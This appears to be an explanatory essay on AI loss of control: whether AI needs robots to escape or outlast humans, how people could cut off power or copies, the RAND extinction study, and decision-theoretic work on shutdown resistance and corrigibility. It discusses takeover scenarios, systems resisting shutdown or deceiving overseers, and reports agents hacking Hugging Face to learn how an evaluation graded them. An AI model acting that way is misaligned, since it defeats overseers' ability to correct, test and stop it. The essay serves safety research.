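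Both arguments depend on people being alarmed by what they saw, but they might be pleased, because companies have good commercial reasons to build the same machines openly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This calculation excludes repairs and electricity, and it is based on the robot working as fast as the worker. If the robot worked at a third of that speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, it would still pay for itself in a little over eight months. A short working life could make it uneconomic. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, which would not be worth buying however good its software was.

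Binder assumes AI that can do any cognitive work people do, which present systems can't. On that assumption, Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Binder also thinks a ban would be very hard to maintain, because a US state that kept the robots out would lose business to its neighbours and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Cotra similarly doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Meta's trials already look like a modest version of the practice AI Impacts thought would expose a system, except that Meta is running them itself to save labour.

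This reply is convincing about secrecy, since a misaligned system would not need to hide a robot factory that its owners had built openly. It is less convincing about control. Companies that build robots for profit would own them, know where they are and be able to decide how to stop them, so the AI system would still have to take them over. The build-out would also leave time to prepare, since Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. The risk is that people will come to depend on the robots so much during those years that attacking them would wreck the economy.

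### What a body is needed for

Whether an AI system needs robots depends on what it is trying to do. People who think a network connection is enough are mostly thinking of a system that escapes its operators or seizes power. The arguments that it would need robots are strongest when the system has to do without people for years.

| Outcome | Without robots | What robots would add |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown for days or weeks | Possible if the system can run on computers its operators don't control | Little, apart from warning of people approaching |
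| Avoiding shutdown for years | Possible while people supply power and parts, knowingly or not | Fewer people to pay or deceive |
| Causing a disaster | Possible through networks or human helpers | Direct physical harm, perhaps by many machines at once |
| Ruling over people | Possible in principle if enough people obey | Force, and less need for cooperation |
| Outlasting humanity | Not possible for long with today's infrastructure | The means of survival, unless some other technology provides them |

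Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work. She finds self-sufficiency a useful concept partly because a system attempting a takeover would try to depend less on people, and someone could watch for the steps it took. *Embodied AI* instead distinguishes between software without a body, which can contribute to an injury, and a robot, which can cause one directly.

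Dependence on people restrains only some AI systems. AI Impacts points out that its argument applies to systems with long-term goals, which have a reason to survive. An AI system might cause a catastrophe that it would not survive, just as people sometimes commit murder and then suicide. A system without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, but the prospect of its own destruction would also deter it less.

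For a system that plans ahead, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* distinguishes an attempt to take over the world from more moderate steps, such as interfering with shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The essay argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that a system could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the system faces a harder choice, because if it tried and failed, it could lose whatever it might have gained by cooperating. A system that still needed technicians would have good reason to avoid an open fight with them, though it might quietly delay its own shutdown. It would have less to lose from a fight as robots under its control took over the technicians' jobs.

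## The view that people could still cut it off

AI systems depend on people to run power stations and repair servers, mostly at sites that other people can find, though robots may one day do this work. People who doubt that AI would be unstoppable start from this dependence. Some of them also argue that people can limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. Others, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, question the arguments that AI systems would seek power at all.

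### Power, heat and known addresses

An AI system runs only while its chips have power and cooling. An eight-chip server turns nearly all of its 10 kilowatts into heat, enough to warm the air in a sealed 100-cubic-metre room by about one degree Celsius every 12 seconds. The real rise would be slower because the walls and equipment would absorb some of the heat, but the chips would soon slow down or shut off to avoid damage. Someone who couldn't get into the server room could therefore stop the machines by turning off the cooling from outside.

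Large sites are the easiest to cut off. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts needs its own high-voltage connection, which the utility can switch off. The site's diesel generators would then burn roughly 25,000 litres of fuel an hour, most of a road tanker's load, so drivers would have to keep delivering more. Withholding new chips and spare parts would work far more slowly.

An AI's physical dependence on people is less useful for stopping it if it runs at a small site. A hidden headquarters of the kind Karnofsky imagines, with about 1,000 chips, would draw only one or two megawatts, including the rest of the servers and their cooling. People could cut its power as easily as a large site's, but they would have to find the building first.

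### Local and global cut-offs

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, considers a local cut-off easy and a worldwide one almost impossible. He told Hall that local measures could be enough for incidents like those seen so far. Defenders can isolate a system with existing security tools if they know where it is running. For worst cases, he has explored the much more speculative idea of using AI agents to hunt down and disrupt a rogue one.

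The main difference between cutting off an AI system in one place and cutting it off worldwide is the information and authority required. Each cable is just as easy to unplug, but one may be in a building that nobody has identified, in a country whose government doesn't want to help. People could avoid the search by switching off whole cloud regions or large parts of the internet, but that would also cut off hospitals, banks and the investigators.

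Cutting a system off locally works only until it has spread. Copying a large model can take hours or days, so its operators might have between an afternoon and a week to act once the transfer began. They could use that time well only if they had already agreed who may shut the system down and on what evidence. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, added that people might have to decide before they had all the information.

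### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even a system that had spread might be unable to cause human extinction. In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues published a study of whether AI could do so. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because survivors might rebuild.

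They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI system launched them all, people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three ways AI might bring about a launch: a government might give AI a part in the decision, AI might deceive the people who decide, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to lead to extinction.

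The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave fewer than 4,000. The team thought that several pathogens together might kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to pursue them after the people who ran its power stations had died. The team could not determine whether disease was likely to cause extinction, and did not rule it out.

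The remaining route was to overheat the planet. A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere habitable, and that is less than the weight of plastic people make each year. Carbon dioxide would not do this, because people could move towards the poles. The team accepted this route as a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, though it could not say what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale without international monitors finding out.

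According to the study, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to get people to help it and hide what it was doing. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still thinks extinction would be immensely hard to cause, and he opposes halting AI development because of such an uncertain danger.

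People could try to stop an AI system from meeting these requirements by keeping it away from weapons controls, inspecting chemical plants, and keeping humans in some of the jobs that a data centre depends on. But the study's method can't show that such efforts would succeed. The three researchers' failure to find a workable plan is some evidence that such plans are rare, though it is weaker evidence that a system better at planning would also fail. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might combine methods. For example, a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived.

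### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because an attacker who wants power seldom has to kill a whole population. In May 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time, because people would no longer be able to stop it.

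The group also sees no reason for such a system to use only the three methods RAND examined. It might hire people to do physical work that the study expected robots to do, or spread beliefs that make people unwilling to resist.

The point about time seriously weakens the study's reassurance, much of which rests on the difficulty of reaching the last survivors before the machinery fails. A system securely in control would have no such deadline. But the argument assumes that people have already lost control, and the Dutch example doesn't show how that would happen. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could keep bombing it. Dutch commanders had no way to shut down the German air force, whereas an AI system that threatened a government would have to protect its servers while it carried out the threat, perhaps against several governments at once.

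### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI system that outlasted its opponents would still have to maintain itself. AI Impacts discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second, and points out that both sides can lose a conflict. Much of what chip engineers learn on the job is not written down, and even other organisations with their own engineers have found it difficult to copy, so an AI system that had read every manual might still be unable to run a chip factory.

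Better robots alone would not solve this problem. Most people have fully capable hands, yet they still find it hard to learn a trade.

One reader commented on the AI Impacts post that it overlooks partial solutions because it never tries to solve these problems as an AI system would. For example, a system could keep the skilled people alive and force or persuade them to work. AI Impacts answers that the system would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the world, and that this is much harder than winning over a few chosen helpers. But those people already cooperate for wages, and many of them know little about who owns the company they work for, so a system that controlled their employers could leave their jobs mostly unchanged.

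The AI system could also learn from human workers first. If they wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces, as Cotra imagines, recordings of every shift would capture some of the knowledge that AI Impacts describes. Companies have ordinary business reasons to collect such recordings, so the practice might not alarm anyone.

Existing chips would give the system more time. Suppose it started with 10 million chips, needed 10,000 to run, and lost half its stock every five years. It would have about fifty years before it ran short, enough time for many failed attempts to build a chip factory. It would still need machines that could replace broken parts and well over 10 megawatts of power. The AI Impacts argument is therefore much stronger today than it would be in a world with millions of capable robots. Timothy B. Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubt that such a world will arrive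 soon.

A system with long-term plans has a good reason to keep people alive, at least for a while, because they know things that were never written down. But those people might still be unable to switch the system off.

### Limiting power rather than capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general case for control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors in it. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people can keep even a very capable system from gaining much power.

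Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Under the security principle of least privilege, the agent would have access to only one account. A circuit breaker would halt payments automatically if they passed a set limit. A delay would make each transfer reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI model could watch for odd patterns. None of these measures requires the agent to have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a person should approve every action, because that removes most of the benefit of automation and the reviewer tends to start approving actions without checking them.

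Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch most dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power. They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it.

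Their case would be weaker if AI systems could easily talk people into helping them. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that existing tests involve only small sacrifices, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. This criticism of the tests is fair, but an AI system that wanted a server or a warehouse could pay well for it, and the person renting it out would not knowingly be acting against their own interests.

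The pair extended the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025. They argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. According to the guide, achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that such controls suit systems of roughly human ability and could give people valuable time, but would fail against far more capable systems. Good passwords, for example, protect an email account from ordinary criminals but do little against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Ordinary security also assumes that people know which tools and colleagues they can trust, while a spy agency has to consider whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The paper also questions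 whether institutions will be as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this mostly happened without the institutions' involvement.

The disagreement depends partly on the kind of external limit placed on the system. A manual power switch in a locked building is more dependable than a password, because hacking can't move the switch, while a password restrains an AI system only until the system obtains it. Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor list are software, so a system good enough at breaking into computers could disable them. Their analysis also excludes military AI, although armed machines would be the most dangerous for people to approach.

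### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A year after the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed real incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

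Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system. The last admission affects their argument most, because in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay a system gains access to important things gradually, by behaving well with less important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the damage during a test, when their developer should still have been finding out whether to trust them.

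The two still think the incidents support much of their view. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that people discovered what such agents were doing while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They expect extra money to do more good if companies spend it on control rather than alignment. But they are now much more cautious than the guide, writing that control is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. Public incidents are also poor evidence of how well other agents might hide, because people are most likely to catch the agents that hide badly.

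In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) had already said that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through AI that repeatedly improves itself. The guide had said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because of bottlenecks outside the system. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in this way within about ten years, and predicts very fast but continuous progress. It agrees that controls can work while AI is still close to human ability, so the two sides are closer about present systems than the titles of their essays suggest.

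### Copies that nobody can remove

These sceptics, Vermeer included, don't claim that people could reliably delete a system that had spread widely. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay about people who misuse AI. They accept that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones. Nobody can recall a downloadable model once thousands of people have saved copies.

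Narayanan and Kapoor propose protecting what the copies might attack. When worms first spread across the internet, people patched software faster, improved browsers and operating systems, and paid outsiders to report security flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Similar work would protect a hospital or a power grid against both rogue AI systems and human criminals. They expect the transition to be rough, because many schools, hospitals and small government agencies have weak defences, and they concede that the US government has a poor record of organising this kind of work.

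The sceptics deny that a system has won once nobody can find every copy. A small copy on a stolen gaming computer could survive for years and accomplish little, as long as people controlled the large data centres, the power supply and the machines that could do serious damage. That would change if the copies could buy or steal chips faster than people found them, or if people gave AI systems control of the equipment needed to stop the copies.

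## Whether a system can be built to accept being switched off

Some researchers hope to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. If they succeeded, a system that had spread to many machines would be much less of a problem, since each copy would stop on command.

Most of this work uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Here, saying that a system "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it would reliably choose the first.

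### Why staying on helps with most goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves. In 2012 Nick Bostrom developed this idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

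Suppose an agent has a ten-hour job and a 20% chance of being switched off before it finishes. If it can disable the off switch in six minutes, doing so raises its chance of finishing from 80% to nearly 100%. The calculation is the same whether the job is curing a disease or sorting invoices, and it doesn't depend on the agent fearing death.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument that agents have reason to avoid being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The agent has further choices after entering either room, but none after shutting down. For most ways of assigning rewards to these three outcomes, the agent gets a higher long-run average reward by entering one of the rooms than by shutting down.

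Not every goal favours staying on. A system whose only goal is to answer one question gains little from running for another hour. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a system may have several goals. If one is to respect people's wishes, resisting shutdown could help with some goals and harm others, so the outcome depends on how the system weighs them. He also points out that arguments about existential risk need a stronger conclusion than the usual one, namely that systems would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would be bad for many goals.

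Thorstad is right that the general argument doesn't establish this, but the argument is still a reason to worry about ordinary shutdown, because a system could do serious damage well short of ending civilisation while people tried to turn it off.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible system would have to meet:

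1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it and switch it off, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues think that penalising a system for deception or for blocking its shutdown button would give it a reason to search for kinds of manipulation the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

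Armstrong (2010) proposes a more promising design in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable system could take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues examine this idea in a small model. The system acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and then the system acts again. Let *N* be the value the system expects from its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, and *S* the value it expects from shutting down if somebody does. If *S* is lower than *N*, the system gains by preventing the press. If *S* is higher, it gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing something alarming. The designers therefore add a correction to the value of the pressed case:

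*f* = *N* − *S*.

The system's expected score is now *N* whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any of that score to influence the button. If *N* is 100 and *S* is 10, the correction is 90. Once somebody presses the button, the system shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever it does next and shutting down still scores best.

This design does not meet the fourth condition. Suppose the system is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower *N* by 1 point. If it skips this work, *N* rises to 101. *S* might fall to −1,000, because the machines would keep running after a shutdown. But the correction would then rise to 1,101, so the system would expect 101 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore skips the work, however dangerous the machines are, because the correction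 fully offsets the fall in *S*.

The system may also cause its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If the system builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. *N* then becomes 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. By the same reasoning, if people tended to switch the system off after good news, it would have an incentive to change that habit.

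Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the compensation that causes it also makes the system indifferent. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem but produces systems that act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest a very different design in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They would give a system the final goal of being shut down and have it do useful work to achieve that goal. If it escaped human control and reached its off switch, it would switch itself off. Until then, it might threaten or harm people to make them do so. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger is less serious than it looks, but a system that could not reach its switch would have exactly the incentive that Soares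 and colleagues warned about.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed making systems uncertain about what people want. In their off-switch game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know whether a particular action would be good for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, letting the person switch it off if they object.

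Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the person always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8, which is still better than switching off, worth 0. The table compares this case with one in which the robot is 95% confident that the action is good.

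| Robot's choice | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 6.35 |

With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to the fallible judge at about 82% confidence. At 95% confidence, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

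If the robot's confidence is justified, the person is better off on average when the robot acts. But the robot would also stop deferring when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

The result also requires a robot that cares about the person's preferences, so that a decision to switch it off is evidence about what it is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the robot values only paperclips, and the action would make ten. If the person would allow the action 60% of the time, the robot gets ten paperclips by acting at once and six on average by waiting. The person's objection gives it no reason to think that the action would make fewer paperclips.

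A system designed to follow people's preferences may still resist correction if the rule that points it at those preferences is flawed. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain about what satisfies them but not about the rule itself.

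The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) that even a system that is uncertain about what people prefer might not defer to them. First, it might not value learning. A system that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects to lose by getting free information, but some other systems would, such as one unusually averse to risk. Second, a system that does value learning might not be certain that waiting would reveal what people prefer. The system's builders would have to rule out both possibilities.

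### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, studies a system that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves that a system will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the opposite. The proof makes six assumptions:

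- The system's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts it would do next.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to a shift in probability from one to the other.
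- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A in place of B.

Given these assumptions, the result isn't surprising, and a system with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safe. Thornley's second theorem suggests that such systems will be rare. It assumes that a system's preferences are complete, meaning that whenever the system doesn't prefer either of two prospects, it is exactly indifferent between them, so any improvement to one would make the system prefer it.

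Thornley's example is a system that discovers facts. It might find zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or zero to five before a late one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the system prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run and so has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

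According to Thornley's third theorem, the more patient a system is, the more it would sacrifice to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose a fact-finding system would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It would then also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. But a system without patience would be of little use, because it would never do any preparatory work.

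Developers might train the system to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, which would break the third assumption. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. If developers penalised the system for blocking the button, it might learn to avoid only the penalised methods and still mislead or threaten people, build a decoy button, or create a version of itself that ignores the real one. Even a general aversion to tampering could be too weak when the system had an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

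### A request as evidence

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorem describes what a system would do when nobody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could likewise change what a system believes, since people who ask urgently may know about a danger. A system that values people's wishes could also care about the request itself. Such a system would not be indifferent to tampering with the button after someone had asked it to stop.

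The off-switch game can show how much a request to stop might change a robot's decision. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that its action is good, and the person errs 30% of the time. After the person says stop, the robot's confidence should fall to about 89%. Carrying on is then still worth about 6.7 points, so the robot ignores the request. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, carrying on would be worth about −100, and the robot would stop.

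Thorstad's argument therefore works best in the cases that concern him most, as long as the system knows a catastrophe is possible and counts it as bad. It is less reassuring about an agent that is deleting a company's files and is almost sure it should finish.

A system that placed no value on people's welfare would learn from a request to shut down only that somebody was about to stop it. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects such a system has to defend that assumption. His dog doesn't always obey, he writes, "but he will not eat me", and he argues that sometimes disobeying people is likewise very different from causing an existential catastrophe after they have emphatically asked the system not to.

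This is a fair criticism of what the theorems prove. But people want an off switch partly in case they have given a system the wrong values, and they can't rely on a switch that works only when those values are mostly right.

### What training teaches about shutdown

A system's response to a request depends on what it learned in training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider a system in a situation it never met during training. It can either shut down and collect one last reward or go to a state it can revisit for further rewards. Training did not settle how much the system values these states. According to Thorstad, Krakovna and Kramár treat every set of values consistent with good performance in training as equally likely.

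Suppose a system can either shut down or keep returning to one other state. If shutting down is worth 100 and the other state is worth 1 per visit, or 20 over the system's whole future, the system shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and the other state is worth 100 per visit, or 2,000 in total, so the system stays on. Provided that the system doesn't discount the future too heavily, swapping the values turns every set that favours shutdown into an equally likely set that opposes it. The chance that the system shuts down is therefore at most one half. If there are nine states it can revisit, the chance is at most one in ten.

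Thorstad objects that people learn general concepts and apply them to new cases. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably walk away, even though there are many other things they could do with it, because they have learned about theft in general. Current AI systems also learn general concepts, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour an unfamiliar one.

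The objection is convincing against the assumption that all sets of values are equally likely, but a system can still learn a general lesson that is wrong. The agent that went to the coin's old position had learned a rule that worked throughout its training. If a system's training rewards it for finishing tasks and almost never for stopping halfway, it might learn that interruptions are obstacles, and we can't determine whether it will by counting possible values.

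### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a safeguard meant to work even if a system has bad goals. He would train the system to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is one possible course of the system's operation up to shutdown. The system might, for example, prefer more paperclips to fewer when two trajectories are the same length, but it would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many paperclips either contained, and would choose between them at random.

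Such preferences are incomplete, so the second and third theorems don't apply. Thornley compares them to someone's taste in ice cream. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Adding chips improves the mint but doesn't make the person prefer it to pistachio. With POST, no improvement to a run is large enough to make the system prefer it to a run of a different length.

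A system that resisted shutdown at random would still be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent system in the real world never chooses between options that fix how long it will run, because every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He then argues that such a system won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the owner to bias the spin.

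Thornley's example is a misaligned system that values only paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A system that maximised expected paperclips would resist being switched off. A system with Thornley's preferences only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time. Whether shutdown comes early or late, the system gets one more paperclip by not resisting, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is still to make paperclips.

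This guarantee covers only resistance that would make the system do worse at its task. If an action helps with the task however long the system runs, and also makes the system harder to stop, the system would take it. A reply posted with a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a paper on training such systems, concedes that this applies to creating subagents. It adds that exact copies would also accept shutdown, and that the system wouldn't sacrifice performance to hide them. But if a system copied itself to a thousand servers to work faster, people would still have to get the shutdown command to every copy.

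### Training coin collectors

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained simple agents to have these preferences. Each agent moved around a grid of at most five squares by five, collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed its shutdown. It played each grid 32 times in a row with no memory of earlier rounds. The reward for collecting a coin of value *c* was

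λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *i* is the round number, *a* is the number of earlier rounds of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage that long rounds would get from having more coins in reach. The constant λ was 0.9.

Suppose a run can be long or short, and the agent chose long in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9, while a short run would multiply it by about 1.11. The agent therefore gets more reward by varying the length. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate on purpose, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

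The researchers trained agents on 976 grids using two standard learning algorithms, then ran the final test on 200 unseen grids. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing both equally often). Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0, while the new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77. On a single grid, a score of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%.

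The new agents also collected about 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the new agents from fitting the training grids too closely. A later version of the work found that similar training made small language models less likely to pay to delay shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this measure can overrate an agent's usefulness. Suppose an agent could collect 2 coins in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would take the 100, while a perfectly neutral agent would collect 51 on average. The neutral agent would still get full marks for usefulness, because the measure compares its coins only with the most it could collect in the run length it chose. With two lengths the loss can approach half the coins, and with ten, nine tenths. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge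 that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. His mistake is ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than go to jail, but a neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. Thornley's reply shows that the agent is consistent, but its owner still gets fewer coins.

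The loss of usefulness may be smaller outside the grids. Thornley expects a deployed system to behave roughly like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die. Such a person could still keep accounts or write software well. The loss would be greatest in jobs where the system ought to keep itself running.

### When the system has a body

The theorems don't specify whether the system has a body. In Thornley's model, a system resists by lowering the probability of shutdown, whether by blocking a door or by copying itself to another server. A robot might lower that probability by keeping people away from its power source, but this would take time and energy it could have used for its task. A patient system with complete preferences might accept that loss, but one with Thornley's preferences would not, so his guarantee applies more clearly to physical resistance than to a software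 change that takes no time or energy.

Shutdown is also harder to define for a system with a body, because the system may take time to reach a safe state. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system constructing a building. If it has to take down the unfinished structure, parts of the system must stay active for hours or days. Its designers would have to specify when shutdown is complete, or the system could use the shutdown work as a reason to keep running.

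Thornley's remedy could cause trouble for a delivery robot that has to make a detour to recharge. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot with these preferences wouldn't make the detour, because the only benefit is a better chance of running longer. If its designers instead treated a flat battery as a failure at the task, the robot would have a reason to keep itself charged, and might resist someone who tried to stop it by blocking its way to the charger.

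### Tests that could settle the dispute

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all values that fit an agent's training are equally likely. Researchers could test it by training agents to honour some kinds of shutdown request, then giving them kinds left out of the training. If the assumption is right, the agents should resist the unfamiliar requests more often as the number of alternatives to shutdown grows. If agents learn general lessons, as Thorstad expects, the number of alternatives should matter little.

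To test his claim that a request to stop is evidence, researchers could vary how confident an agent is that it is right and how good the reasons are that people give for stopping it. If the agent complies only when it is unsure, people can't count on it to stop when it is confidently wrong.

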